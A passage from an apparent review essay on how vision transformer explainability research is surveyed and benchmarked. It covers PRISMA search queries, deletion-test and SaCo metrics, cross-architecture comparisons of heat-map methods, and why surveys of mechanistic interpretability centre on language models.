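One way to test a query is to choose known papers and check whether it would find them. The eight studies below had all appeared, at least as preprints, by 16 February 2024. Along with work already mentioned, they include *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* by Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), which compares the internal representations of the two kinds of network.

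In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) carried out a PRISMA review of explainability in attention-based models that combine several kinds of input. They searched Scopus and Web of Science and printed both search strings in full. The strings match titles that contain "XAI" (explainable AI) or a word beginning with "explain" or "interpret". They also match titles that contain "tell us" or a word beginning with "mean" or "represent", if the paper's database entry includes a word beginning with "explain" or "interpret". Further conditions require terms such as "transformer", "attention" and "image".

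| Study | "Explainability" in title or abstract | Among the 95 papers | Title meets Kibria and colleagues' condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf, Beyond Attention (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues, patch interactions (2023) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xie and colleagues, ViT-CX (2023) | No | No | No |
| Caron and colleagues, DINO (2021) | No | No | No |
| Raghu and colleagues (2021) | No | No | No |
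| Ghiasi and colleagues (2022) | No | No | No |
| Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) | No | No | Yes |
| Darcet and colleagues, registers (2023) | No | No | No |

All eight mention transformers in the title or abstract, so whether a search finds them depends on the other word. Fantozzi and Naldi's query finds two of the eight. This is only an illustration, because eight hand-picked papers can't show what share of the literature a query finds, and a sample of heat-map papers would probably have given a higher number.

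The wording alone was enough to exclude all six papers, though Scopus's coverage may also have contributed to some of the misses. The conference for the papers by Gandelsman and colleagues and by Darcet and colleagues did not take place until May 2024, and Ghiasi and colleagues' study was a preprint. Coverage is unlikely to explain why DINO and ViT-CX were missed. DINO appeared in the same 2021 conference proceedings as the Generic Attention-model paper, and ViT-CX appeared in the same 2023 proceedings as a paper on recommending products. Both of those other papers are among the 95.

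The longer query also finds two of the eight by title. It gains the paper by Gandelsman and colleagues, whose title begins with "Interpreting", and loses the one by Ma and colleagues, whose title uses "Visualizing and Understanding". It misses ViT-CX because "explain" with a wildcard matches "explainable" and "explaining" but not the "explanation" in its title. Gandelsman and colleagues' paper still wouldn't have entered the review, because Kibria and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed work published by 31 January 2024.

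Researchers who study a ViT's internals often describe their work in ordinary language, such as what a model "learns", how it "sees" or what it "needs". Adding more synonyms for "explainability" to a search would therefore help only so much, and searching for "learn" or "see" would return a large part of computer vision.

Following citations from known papers is a better way to find such work, though the results depend on how it is done. Kibria and colleagues found 94 papers that cited a study by Chefer and colleagues, of which 62 remained after exclusions. They considered only the most cited 15%, nine papers, and added none. Among the 50 works that the Chefer study cited, a similar filter left five candidates, and they added one. Ranking by citations keeps the work manageable but favours older, well-known papers.

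The reviewers also tried screening papers with a language model, LLaMA 3.1, but made all the final decisions themselves. After full-text reading, they found that nine of its 65 judgements were wrong. In two of those nine cases, it would have excluded a paper that the reviewers kept. PRISMA asks reviewers to describe the automated tools they use, and this description shows readers what kind of error to expect.

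The final set has 55 papers. Each study had to use a multimodal, generative or "multichannel" model (one that processes several versions of the same input), so a study of an ordinary ViT that classifies photographs would usually be out of scope. The review also excludes studies that rely on "ablation studies or other ways" of validating a model without applying an established explanation technique. Ablation, which means removing parts of a model to see what changes, is a standard way to test claims about internal mechanisms, so a mechanistic study might match the search query and still be excluded during screening.

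Even a search for one named method can miss relevant papers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audits how researchers apply Grad-CAM, a heat-map method designed for convolutional networks, to ViTs. It notes that researchers use the name inconsistently and that it may appear only in an appendix, a figure caption or the code. The paper calls its audit a "systematic but bounded snapshot" and doesn't claim to have found every relevant paper. That phrase describes the results of a database search more accurately than Fantozzi and Naldi's "whole production".

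### Medical reviews and the exclusion of preprints

PRISMA flow diagrams also appear in reviews of how doctors and engineers use ViTs. In *Vision Transformers in Medical Computer Vision*, Parvaiz, Khalid and colleagues (2022) searched PubMed, Springer, IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect and Google Scholar, and found 11,060 papers. They removed 3,060 duplicates, then rejected 7,600 of the remaining 8,000 papers, some for being unrelated to transformers and others for using the word in a different sense. They screened the last 400 again, excluding preprints, and kept 80.

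They searched for broad terms such as "classification", "X-rays" and "transformer" and kept 0.7% of what they found, whereas Fantozzi and Naldi kept 34%. A broad search returns more irrelevant papers, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the selection was 50 times as strict. To judge a review's selectivity, a reader needs to know why papers were rejected as well as how many.

The reasons for exclusion are less clear at the last stage, where 320 papers were excluded. Parvaiz and colleagues mention preprints but don't say how many of the 320 were preprints. They also require "proper evaluation metrics" without defining "proper". They list their keywords and say they combined them with AND and OR, but they don't print the combinations, so nobody could repeat the search exactly, even with the flow diagram.

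The case for excluding preprints is stronger in medicine than in ViT explainability. A doctor reading about a diagnostic model has good reason to want peer-reviewed evidence, and Ali and colleagues also exclude preprints. But a review of how ViTs function that followed this rule in February 2024 would have left out the work on CLIP's attention heads and on registers. Reviewers of ViT explainability could include preprints and label them, which would let cautious readers skip them.

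These medical reviews are systematic reviews of ViTs, but not of ViT explainability. Parvaiz and colleagues group the papers they review by task, such as classification or segmentation, and none of their listed search terms concerns explanation. It would be misleading to count their review as a systematic review of interpretability, or to overlook Fantozzi and Naldi's.

### Whether protocols exist

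Fantozzi and Naldi systematically reviewed transformer explainability in 2024, and Kibria and colleagues did the same for multimodal models in 2025. Kibria and colleagues also list the 2024 review as systematic in their own comparison. Neither review is specific to ViTs, so there may still be no systematic review of ViT explainability alone.

Page and colleagues treat a protocol as a document separate from the finished review and refer reviewers to another guideline, PRISMA-P, for writing one. Fantozzi and Naldi mention no such document. Protocols do exist in the looser sense of a search procedure that others can reuse. For *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, the first author designed the search, the two co-authors checked it, and anyone can adapt the printed search strings.

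It is still an open question whether any review protocol covers mechanistic work on ViTs. Neither review can settle it, because neither query contains terms such as "circuit", "sparse autoencoder" or "activation patching". To show that no protocol covers this work, someone would have to search protocol registers, journals and preprint servers for those terms and publish the search.

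## Experimental comparisons of explanation methods

Some surveys also run the methods they describe on the same images and score the results. *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant and colleagues, 2023) did this a month after Kashefi and colleagues posted their review. According to Fantozzi and Naldi, the study covers 9 papers on methods made for convolutional networks and 14 on methods made for ViTs, and uses five criteria to judge the methods.

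The study's own figures are different. Its overview table has 18 methods, nine of each kind, and the team ran 13 of them and judged them on four criteria. They also define a fifth criterion, localization, which tests whether a heat map picks out the object. They left it out because it requires people to mark the objects first and because, they argue, it measures agreement with human judgement rather than with the model.

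### Thirteen methods on one ViT

Stassin and colleagues compared 13 methods on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 14 metrics. They also scored a map of random numbers as a check. Seven of the methods were first used with convolutional networks: Input Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, RISE, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. The other six were designed for transformers: attention rollout, Beyond Attention, the Generic Attention-model, TAM, Beyond Intuition and Transformer Input Sampling.

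| Criterion | What it tests | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the high-scoring pixels matter to the prediction | 6 |
| Complexity | How far the map concentrates on a few pixels | 3 |
| Randomization | Whether the map changes with a different class or random model weights | 2 |
| Robustness | Whether the map stays stable when the image changes slightly | 3 |

Other researchers also divide explanation quality into several properties. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods, sorts the tests in those papers by the property each one measures.

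### The deletion test

The deletion test is a common way to measure faithfulness. Stassin and colleagues use a version called selectivity. They divide the image into patches, remove them from highest to lowest score, and record the model's confidence in the chosen class after each removal. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall early.

Suppose a model classifies a photograph as "zebra" with a confidence of 0.90, and the photograph has four patches, showing the zebra's neck, its flank, some grass and the sky. Map A ranks the patches in that order, and map B ranks them in reverse.

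| Patches removed | Confidence, map A | Confidence, map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve. With n patches, and confidence fₖ after k removals, it is

Area = (1/n) · Σ (fₖ₋₁ + fₖ)/2, summed from k = 1 to n.

The average for map A is (0.70 + 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.04)/4 = 0.28, and for map B it is (0.89 + 0.86 + 0.62 + 0.21)/4 ≈ 0.65. Map A has the better score because lower is better.

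The test uses only the order of the scores. A map that gives the neck 0.9 and the flank 0.1 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, provided the other patches rank below them in the same order. Removing a patch means replacing its pixels with another value. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), an earlier study by Stassin's group, found that changing this value had a large effect on the metrics.

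Some of the disagreement among the faithfulness metrics used by Stassin and colleagues may come from the scoring direction. Like the deletion test, their pixel flipping metric removes the highest-scoring pixels first and calculates an area. Yet they treat a larger area as better, which would give a higher score to a map that highlights pixels the model could do without. They report that the random map did badly on every faithfulness metric. On their reading of pixel flipping, this means it had a small area, which would be a good result on the deletion test.

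### Fourteen metrics and no overall ranking

Stassin and colleagues tried to rank the methods but concluded that they couldn't. Only two of the 14 metrics, average sensitivity and maximum sensitivity, gave similar rankings. These are the mean and maximum of the same quantity, how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Beyond Attention came second on both, but second from last on the third robustness metric, which divides the change in the map by the change in the image. The CAM methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM) did best on that metric and worst on the other two.

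Some of the top rankings mean little. The random map came first on one complexity metric, and SmoothGrad came first on another because all its scores fell below the threshold for counting a pixel as important. Grad-CAM got the worst possible score on a randomization metric, apparently because it produced the same map for two different classes. Its maps should normally differ between classes because it uses the gradient of a chosen class, so the implementation may be faulty.

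The faithfulness metrics also separated the methods poorly. One of them, faithfulness correlation, compares the scores of randomly chosen pixels with the effect of removing them. The average results for all the real methods were within 0.029 of each other on this metric. When two variants of Beyond Intuition were compared, one scored better on 54% of the images, close to the 50% expected by chance.

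Stassin and colleagues explained each photograph's labelled class, but the model classified only 72% of the photographs correctly. For the rest, the maps explain a class the model didn't predict. The team looked at these cases and judged the explanations generally sound, because the model had often confused similar breeds of dog or named a second object in the picture. This is reasonable evidence about how the maps look, but it doesn't show that the metrics were unaffected.

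The lack of agreement between metrics isn't limited to ViTs. Stassin and colleagues report that metrics also agreed little on two convolutional networks in their group's earlier study, which applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy ones. They also note that papers proposing new methods mostly rely on two faithfulness metrics, pixel flipping and selectivity. A narrative review that repeats those papers' results will therefore mostly rely on the same two metrics.

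### Random maps that score well

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) examined the deletion test more closely in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, running ten methods on three ViTs and three image datasets. On the usual metrics, which remove pixels cumulatively, random maps did about as well as some of the real methods and occasionally better.

When Wu and colleagues removed the top 30% of pixels from one photograph, the model's confidence fell by more than 0.9, whether they ranked the pixels by Beyond Attention, raw attention or a random map. They suggest that the model fails because an image with so much missing is unlike anything in its training data. If so, the fall in confidence is a poor measure of how much the removed pixels mattered to the prediction.

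The results also depend on the order in which pixels are removed. Integrated Gradients did best of the ten methods when the team removed the highest-scoring pixels first, and worst when it removed the lowest-scoring ones first.

Wu and colleagues propose a different metric, SaCo. It divides the pixels into groups by score, usually ten, and removes each group separately from the intact image. For every pair of groups, it checks whether removing the higher-scoring group lowers confidence at least as much as removing the other. If so, SaCo adds the difference between the two scores to the map's total; otherwise, it subtracts the difference. It then divides the total by the sum of all the differences, which gives a result between −1 and 1, with an expected value of 0 for a random map. In the zebra example, removing only the neck lowers confidence by 0.40 and removing only the sky lowers it by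 0.02, so this pair raises map A's total and reduces map B's.

On ImageNet, the Generic Attention-model scored 0.46, Beyond Attention 0.39, raw attention 0.18 and Grad-CAM 0.11. Adding gradients to attention roughly doubled its score, from 0.18 to 0.38 using only the last layer and from 0.25 to 0.46 using all layers combined. This is evidence for preferring class-specific attention methods to raw attention.

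The finer rankings are less reliable because they change with the number of groups. ATTCAT, which combines attention with each token's contribution to the class score, ranks sixth with five groups, third with ten and second with twenty. SaCo avoids the effects of cumulative removal, but it still paints over pixels, so it doesn't avoid the effects of unnatural images.

### Whether rankings carry over between architectures

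Neither study directly compared ViTs with convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) tested 13 methods on eight models, using the same 1,000 images. The models were a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a standard ViT-B/16 and six later transformer designs: Swin, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and two sizes of EfficientViT. Each explanation was for the class that the model predicted, which avoids the problem with labelled classes.

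The team measured localization with the pointing game and with a stricter measure, the share of the map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random point succeeds in the pointing game about 61% of the time because the boxes around the objects are large, while a random map gets 0.18 on the stricter measure. The team also used faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate, which removes pixels in descending order of score and correlates their scores with the change in the output. The table gives the best methods on the two standard models.

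| Metric | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Grad-CAM and VarGrad, 0.98 | Grad-CAM, 0.93 |
| Share inside the outline | Grad-CAM and VarGrad, 0.58 | Grad-CAM, 0.56 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Grad-CAM++, 0.19 | Attention rollout, 0.09 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Grad-CAM, 0.23 | RISE, 0.09 |
| Sparseness | LIME, 0.76 | LIME, 0.87 |

Grad-CAM thus does well at localization on both models, but a method's success on one architecture only weakly predicts its success on others. When the researchers ranked 11 methods on each model by the pointing game, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT it was 0.17. Near-ties may partly explain these low correlations, since eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50 and tiny differences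 decided their order.

Some of the changes are too large for that explanation. Grad-CAM's pointing-game score fell to 0.55 on the larger EfficientViT, below the score of a random point. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from a late layer, weights each by its average gradient for the class, and adds them up. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's features vary much less across the image than Swin's, and they argue that EfficientViT's less compute-intensive form of attention spreads information too evenly for Grad-CAM to find the object.

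Grad-CAM++ performed poorly even on the standard ViT, where its pointing-game score was 0.49, compared with 0.97 on ResNet-50. Its maximum sensitivity rose from 0.19 to 17.18. The method calculates a separate weight for each location by dividing by a sum of higher-order derivatives. The researchers argue that this sum can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other, which would make the weights unstable. When the test was repeated on 100 images, the median maximum sensitivity was about 2 but the mean was 18, so a few extreme images account for much of the 17.18 figure.

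The repeat also used a different implementation, and plain Grad-CAM's maximum sensitivity on the ViT was 0.27 instead of 1.94. Readers choosing a heat-map method therefore need to know which model, software and layer a comparison used.

The best score can also be misleading. Attention rollout was the most stable method on the ViT, but its maps are nearly flat and it scored only 0.64 on the pointing game. LIME scores whole regions of the image, so its sparseness partly results from its coarse resolution.

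Faithfulness correlation did not distinguish the methods here either (p = 0.57 in a test for any difference between them). This supports Stassin and colleagues' finding, although both teams used software from the Quantus toolkit and the benchmark team made only 20 random removals per image instead of the default 100. The benchmark team also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. A patch that counted against "zebra" could therefore be scored as if it counted for it, which may have lowered the faithfulness scores of methods with signed output.

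Eight models aren't enough to settle small differences in rank, so the researchers treat only large differences as meaningful, such as SmoothGrad's better localization than plain gradients. The models also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't fully separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

### The metric as an inclusion criterion

All the metrics in these studies need a score for each pixel or patch. The deletion test, for example, removes patches in order of their scores. This requirement excludes methods that don't produce such scores, though none of the three papers lists it as an inclusion criterion.

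Stassin and colleagues describe Partial LRP but didn't test it, because it scores attention heads without directly linking those scores to the input tokens. Wu and colleagues included it as a heat-map method, and with ten groups it ranked fourth of ten. The form of its output, rather than the quality of its explanations, determined whether each comparison included it.

These comparisons can't include a circuit in its usual form, because it doesn't rank patches. They can't include a sparse autoencoder's feature dictionary either. Someone could map where the feature "stripes" is active and run the deletion test on that map, but the result would concern one feature in one picture, not the quality of the dictionary. The comparisons could include the patch totals from Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP, but not its findings about which heads respond to colour or counting.

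The deletion test also needs a class score, so it cannot be used on DINO or masked autoencoders without an added classifier. All three teams tested classifiers, and Nishankar and colleagues leave DINOv2 and masked autoencoders to future work. Some explanation methods depend on a particular architecture. In the 2026 benchmark, attention rollout ran only on the standard ViT because the six later transformers have no class token.

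Stassin and colleagues also left out ViT-CX because its code wasn't available in time, and attention flow because it took too much computation. They say their software can integrate "all available XAI methods for ViTs", but this could be true only of methods that produce heat maps.

These comparisons can help a reader choose a heat-map method for a particular model and metric. Each team chose its methods by judgement and reported no literature search, so the comparisons can't show how much of the research on ViTs consists of heat maps. Nishankar and colleagues' table of earlier benchmarks includes Wu and colleagues' study but omits one by Stassin and colleagues, who had already run seven of the same 13 methods on a ViT-B/16.

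## Mechanistic interpretability surveys and the dominance of language models

Circuits and sparse autoencoders have their own surveys, which cover only some of what the reviews of ViT explainability leave out. Researchers developed most of the methods on language models, so the surveys focus on language models too.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) is, by its own account, the first comprehensive review of the field. Earlier introductions were scattered across blog posts and lists, several of them by the researcher Neel Nanda. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), published three months later, is a guide for beginners. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on unsolved questions, and *A Survey on Mechanistic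 Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that combine images with text. The most recent of these reviews, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers methods up to mid-2026 and discusses whether understanding a model makes it safer.

| Survey | Models in scope | What counts as mechanistic | Where vision comes in |
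|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | No type of model excluded | Work that aims at a complete, causal account of the computation | A call to expand into vision |
| Rai and colleagues | Transformer language models | Any work that describes a model's internals | Background to some of the methods |
| Sharkey and colleagues | No type of model excluded | Work on the mechanisms that let a network generalise | Examples from image models, and a section on a broader range of models |
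| Lin and colleagues | Three families of image-text models | A broad definition that admits heat maps | Only in combination with text |
| Barez and colleagues | Transformers | Work that engages with internals and supports causal claims | Short passages on convolutional, diffusion and image-text models |

### Two criteria and an exception

Barez and colleagues set two criteria for a mechanistic analysis. It must examine the model's internals, such as its neurons, attention heads or learned weights, and not only compare inputs with outputs. It must also support causal claims. Correlation isn't enough for this, so a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing a component or replacing its activations.

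The criteria apply to how a researcher uses a technique, so the same technique can meet them in one study but not in another. A probe that detects some property in a model's activations shows only that the information is there. If the researcher then changes the activations along the direction the probe found, and the model's behaviour changes as expected, the analysis meets both criteria.

The survey's coverage doesn't quite follow the two criteria. Input attribution gets two paragraphs, because it identifies which inputs matter but not the computations that link them to the output. Barez and colleagues also briefly cover causal abstraction, which matches a network's computation to a simpler diagram of causes and effects. They call it "arguably mechanistic" but say that it needs a different theoretical framework. But training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the examples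 it learned from, gets about nine pages, even though Barez and colleagues say it doesn't meet the criteria because many of its methods ignore internal computation.

Barez and colleagues include training data attribution because researchers increasingly use it alongside mechanistic analysis. A mechanistic analysis may suggest where a behaviour came from, and a search of the training data can then test this. The reason is sensible, but it would also justify giving more space to input attribution since, as they note, a heat map can identify pixels for a researcher to remove in a causal test. The choice probably depended on how useful each technique is for studying language models, where tracing a behaviour to the training text is a pressing problem.

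The exception does less harm than the unexplained ones in the review by Kashefi and colleagues, because it is in the scope statement, so a reader who wants heat-map methods knows from the start to look elsewhere. But most of the methods in that review produce heat maps, and someone who learned about ViTs from it would find nearly all of its content condensed here into a short passage on what attribution can't show. The passage uses an image classifier as its example. A saliency map can highlight influential regions of a picture without showing how the model represents the pixels or uses them from layer to layer.

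### A transformer that is not a language model

The survey by Barez and colleagues is in practice about language models, although its scope statement refers to transformers in general, which include ViTs. For example, its definition of a polysemantic neuron (one that responds to several unrelated concepts) refers to the neuron's activation at a token position in an input prompt. Readers have to work out the equivalent for patches in an image themselves.

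Near the end, a section called "Transferability Beyond Transformers" considers whether the methods work elsewhere. Barez and colleagues admit there that researchers have developed and tested them "predominantly in transformer-based autoregressive language models", meaning models that predict each word or word fragment from the ones before it. They then discuss three other kinds of model:

- Convolutional networks, whose local filters may produce more modular circuits than a transformer's. Large-scale studies of features and circuits in modern versions remain scarce.
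- State-space and recurrent models, which update a hidden state as they go through a sequence. It is unclear how to trace a cause through those updates.
- Diffusion models, which generate an image or text by removing noise over many steps. Many current studies judge behaviour by the next word the model predicts, and these models don't work one word at a time.

The section also includes a paragraph on transformers that send each token through a few of many small MLP blocks, and a remark that researchers have adapted some techniques to image-text models "with varying success". It has no entry for ViTs, which don't fit under the heading "beyond transformers" because they are transformers. They don't fit in the main text either, because it deals with language. A section on transfer beyond language models could have included them.

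The omission is odd given the field's history, which the same survey recounts. Some of the first detailed studies of what neural networks learn were of image models. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) visualised the filters of a convolutional network and found edge detectors in its early layers. Olah and colleagues (2020) introduced circuits in their work on InceptionV1, another convolutional image classifier. Rai and colleagues take their three objects of study (features, circuits and universality) from that work, so their taxonomy of language model research originated in research on vision models.

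### Scope by title, purpose or question

Rai and colleagues exclude ViTs by limiting their survey to language models, both in its title and in its definitions. They define a feature as a property of the input that a language model encodes in its activations, and universality as the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different language models and tasks. This definition of universality does not cover whether a circuit in a language model has a counterpart in a ViT, though that would be a natural test of the concept.

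Their definition of mechanistic work is otherwise the loosest among the surveys of language models, since it covers anything that describes a model's internals. They chose it because the term has no settled meaning, and because some researchers complain that people doing mechanistic work ignore older research and rediscover its techniques. An observational study of what a ViT's attention heads do would meet this definition but fail the causal criterion of Barez and colleagues. The survey would still exclude the study, because a ViT is not a language model.

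Bereska and Gavves define mechanistic interpretability by its purpose and distinguish it from three other approaches. Behavioural methods compare inputs with outputs, attributional methods such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients trace a prediction to parts of the input, and concept-based methods look for high-level concepts in the model's representations. These definitions do not restrict the review to language, but when Rai and colleagues compare it with other surveys, they list its findings as "LM properties" (properties of language models). Bereska and Gavves include vision among the domains the field should expand into, which suggests that they saw vision as largely missing from it in 2024.

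Sharkey and colleagues classify interpretability research by the questions that researchers ask. Some researchers try to build models that people can understand by design. Others ask why a model made a particular decision, and have produced methods such as Grad-CAM. Mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a general class of problems. Early examples of their work include feature visualisation and Network Dissection, both from computer vision. The scheme suits a student of ViTs fairly well, because the distinction between explaining one decision and explaining a general ability doesn't depend on the type of input.

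They also use image models to show why researchers can't assume that a network thinks as people do. Some of these models recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and some identify a fish by the fingers of the person holding it. Their contents list broader coverage of model families as one of many open problems.

### Three multimodal families and no place for DINO

The survey by Lin and colleagues looks like the best place to find research on vision. They classify studies by model family, by whether the technique came from language models, and by application. The families are:

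- Contrastive image-text models, such as CLIP, which match pictures with captions.
- Generative image-text models, such as LLaVA, which connect an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures.
- Text-to-image diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion.

DINO fits none of these categories because it has no text encoder, no attached language model and no way of generating an image. A masked autoencoder predicts pixels during pretraining, but never from text, so it isn't a text-to-image model. A ViT trained on class labels is also excluded because it never receives text.

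The title states this limit, so it isn't an error. Lin and colleagues say they chose the three families because these include most of the leading architectures in use. They leave out newer models that both interpret and generate images because they know of no mechanistic studies of them. Such studies do exist for image-only ViTs, which the survey excludes only because they aren't multi-modal. DINO falls outside both this survey, because it isn't multi-modal, and Rai and colleagues' survey, because it isn't a language model.

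Surveys can still include studies of image-only ViTs under another label. Lin and colleagues cite the 2024 paper *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* as an expansion of Gandelsman and colleagues' work on CLIP. They then say that the use of such methods beyond CLIP remains largely unexplored, "particularly in text-to-image and video generation models". A reader interested in DINO would not learn from this passage that the 2024 paper is relevant.

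Lin and colleagues also use "mechanistic" more broadly than Barez and colleagues do. They adopt a general definition of interpretability, the extraction of relevant knowledge that a model has learned, and include Grad-CAM and other heat maps under "feature visualizations". A reader therefore can't tell from the word "mechanistic" in a survey's title whether the methods it covers involve interventions.

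### What can be counted

Murphy writes that most mechanistic research has focused on language models, and Joseph and colleagues, who built the Prisma toolkit, make a similar claim. Neither gives a count. A reliable percentage would require a search that defines "mechanistic" and covers preprints, and none of the five surveys provides such a search. Lin and colleagues describe their review as systematic but report no databases or search terms. Three smaller counts are possible.

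Barez and colleagues say they build on eight surveys. They describe four as surveys of language models, two as surveys of mechanistic interpretability for safety, one as a survey of individual neurons and one as a survey of sparse autoencoders. They describe none as a survey of vision, but their descriptions are brief, so some of these surveys may well include work on images.

The second count covers the 12 techniques that have their own numbered sections in the methods part of Lin and colleagues' survey. Although the survey covers models that process images, seven of the techniques came from research on language models: linear probing, the logit lens, causal tracing, representation decomposition, task vectors, sparse autoencoders and the analysis of single neurons. Lin and colleagues classify the other five as specific to multimodal models, although these include Network Dissection and Grad-CAM,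 which began with convolutional networks.

The third difference is in software. Lin and colleagues name nine interpretability tools for language models and five for all the other models they discuss, counting each cited tool once. Only one of the five is for ViTs, an early toolkit by Joseph from 2023. The nine include SHAP, a general method that also works on images, so the true difference is a little smaller. These counts cover only what two surveys cite, so they can't show how much research exists.

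### Missing tools and trained weights

Joseph and colleagues attribute the slow progress in vision partly to missing tools. Researchers who study language models can use TransformerLens, a library that records and edits a model's activations, and can download pretrained sparse autoencoders. Vision researchers often had to write this code and train the autoencoders themselves before they could begin their experiments.

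Joseph and colleagues provide replacements for most of this. Prisma gives access to more than 75 image and video models through a single interface, which keeps TransformerLens's naming conventions so researchers can move between the two. It includes tools for removing components and for finding circuits automatically. The release has more than 80 sets of trained weights, including sparse autoencoders for every layer of the base-size CLIP and DINO models. For CLIP, it adds transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate an MLP block's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Small ViTs with one to four layers let researchers test an idea with little compute before trying it on a full-size model.

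A lack of tools could plausibly explain why there is less of this research on ViTs, but the cause could also run the other way, because people build tools where there is already interest. People who build a toolkit also have some reason to see the lack of one as the obstacle. If tools were the main problem, studies of circuits and sparse autoencoders in ViTs should have become much more common once Prisma was available, but nobody in these sources has measured whether they did. The released sparse autoencoders are for CLIP and DINO, so someone who wants to study a masked autoencoder would still have to train their own sparse autoencoders.

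### Patches instead of words

A language model has a fixed vocabulary. The word "zebra" enters it as the same token or tokens every time, whereas two image patches from a zebra's flank almost never have the same 768 colour values. This makes it harder to run experiments on images that compare two nearly identical inputs. In a sentence, a researcher can replace one name with another and leave the rest unchanged. To do something similar with a photograph, Żukowska and colleagues had to remove the zebra and fill the hole with an invented background.

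The output is different as well. A popular method for language models is the logit lens, which estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. If h is a token's vector at that layer, Rai and colleagues give it as

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

where LayerNorm rescales the vector and W is the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end, to turn its final vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The researcher can then read off the most likely words. A ViT trained on labels has a classification head that can take the place of W, but its "vocabulary" consists of class names, often 1,000 of them. DINO and masked autoencoders have nothing comparable. Joseph and colleagues suggest that vision models often need other ways of decoding, such as comparing vectors by similarity or generating a picture from them.

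Murphy adds that attention in a ViT is usually dense. Every patch can attend to every other patch, whereas in most language models each token can attend only to earlier ones, which limits the possible routes for information. Joseph and colleagues describe both kinds of model as "decoder-only", but that term refers to models with this restriction, so it doesn't fit a standard ViT.

These are good reasons to expect the work to be harder. They don't explain why so many of the methods moved away from vision, since convolutional networks also process continuous pixels and the first circuits were found in one.

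### Safety priorities

Bereska and Gavves say that a strong motivation towards AI safety helps set mechanistic interpretability apart. Barez and colleagues organise their whole survey around AI safety. They want to solve problems such as detecting deception, understanding how a model refuses dangerous requests and removing hazardous knowledge. These problems arise mainly in systems that hold conversations, write text or act on instructions. Refusal, for example, doesn't arise in a DINO encoder, which turns images into vectors and doesn't take requests.

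Survey authors who choose papers for their relevance to these problems will choose papers about language models, even when equally careful studies of ViTs exist. This explains what the surveys contain better than it explains what researchers study. Barez and colleagues also give scientific curiosity as a reason to study networks, and that reason applies as much to vision models as to language models.

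Vision models have their own safety problems. Lin and colleagues describe work that makes generative image-text models safer by removing harmful directions from their activations, and work that uses sparse autoencoders to remove unwanted concepts from diffusion models. They report that most safety work on models like CLIP retrains the model without studying its internals. A language model that receives images through CLIP depends on what CLIP encodes, so the pasted-text attack that Żukowska and colleagues studied could affect the language model as well as CLIP's own classifications.

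### Does vision need a field of its own?

Researchers disagree about whether to deliberately build a community around mechanistic work on vision, with its own tools, tutorials and lists of open problems. Advocates argue that the most capable AI systems now process images as well as text, so studying only language will leave part of each system unexplained. Language research already has shared concepts and many contributors, and vision research is unlikely to catch up without help.

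They also argue that vision models could teach researchers things that are harder to learn from language models. People already have words for most of what a language model reads and writes, so researchers may be tempted to force its features into familiar categories. Fewer of the things an image model detects have ready-made names, especially if the model, like DINO, was trained without captions. Researchers would have to develop methods for describing unfamiliar concepts, and those methods might then help with language models. Image models can also be much smaller than language models of comparable ability, so fully explaining one is more realistic.

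Sceptics reply that mechanistic interpretability hasn't yet proved clearly useful for any kind of model. They think the urgent task is to show, in one domain, that it can solve a practical problem better than existing methods. If it works for language, they see no obvious reason why it should fail for images, and checking that no new obstacle appears may be enough. They accept some work on vision as a way of spreading the risk, but object to calling it crucial.

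Much of this depends on what has to transfer. Some of the theory has nothing to do with language. The superposition hypothesis, for example, is the claim that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Bereska and Gavves illustrate it with a small model that compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

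Here W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the error Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where aᵢ is the importance of feature i. When features are sparse (only a few are present at a time), they rarely interfere, so the network can store more of them than h has dimensions. The features could be words in text or stripes in an image.

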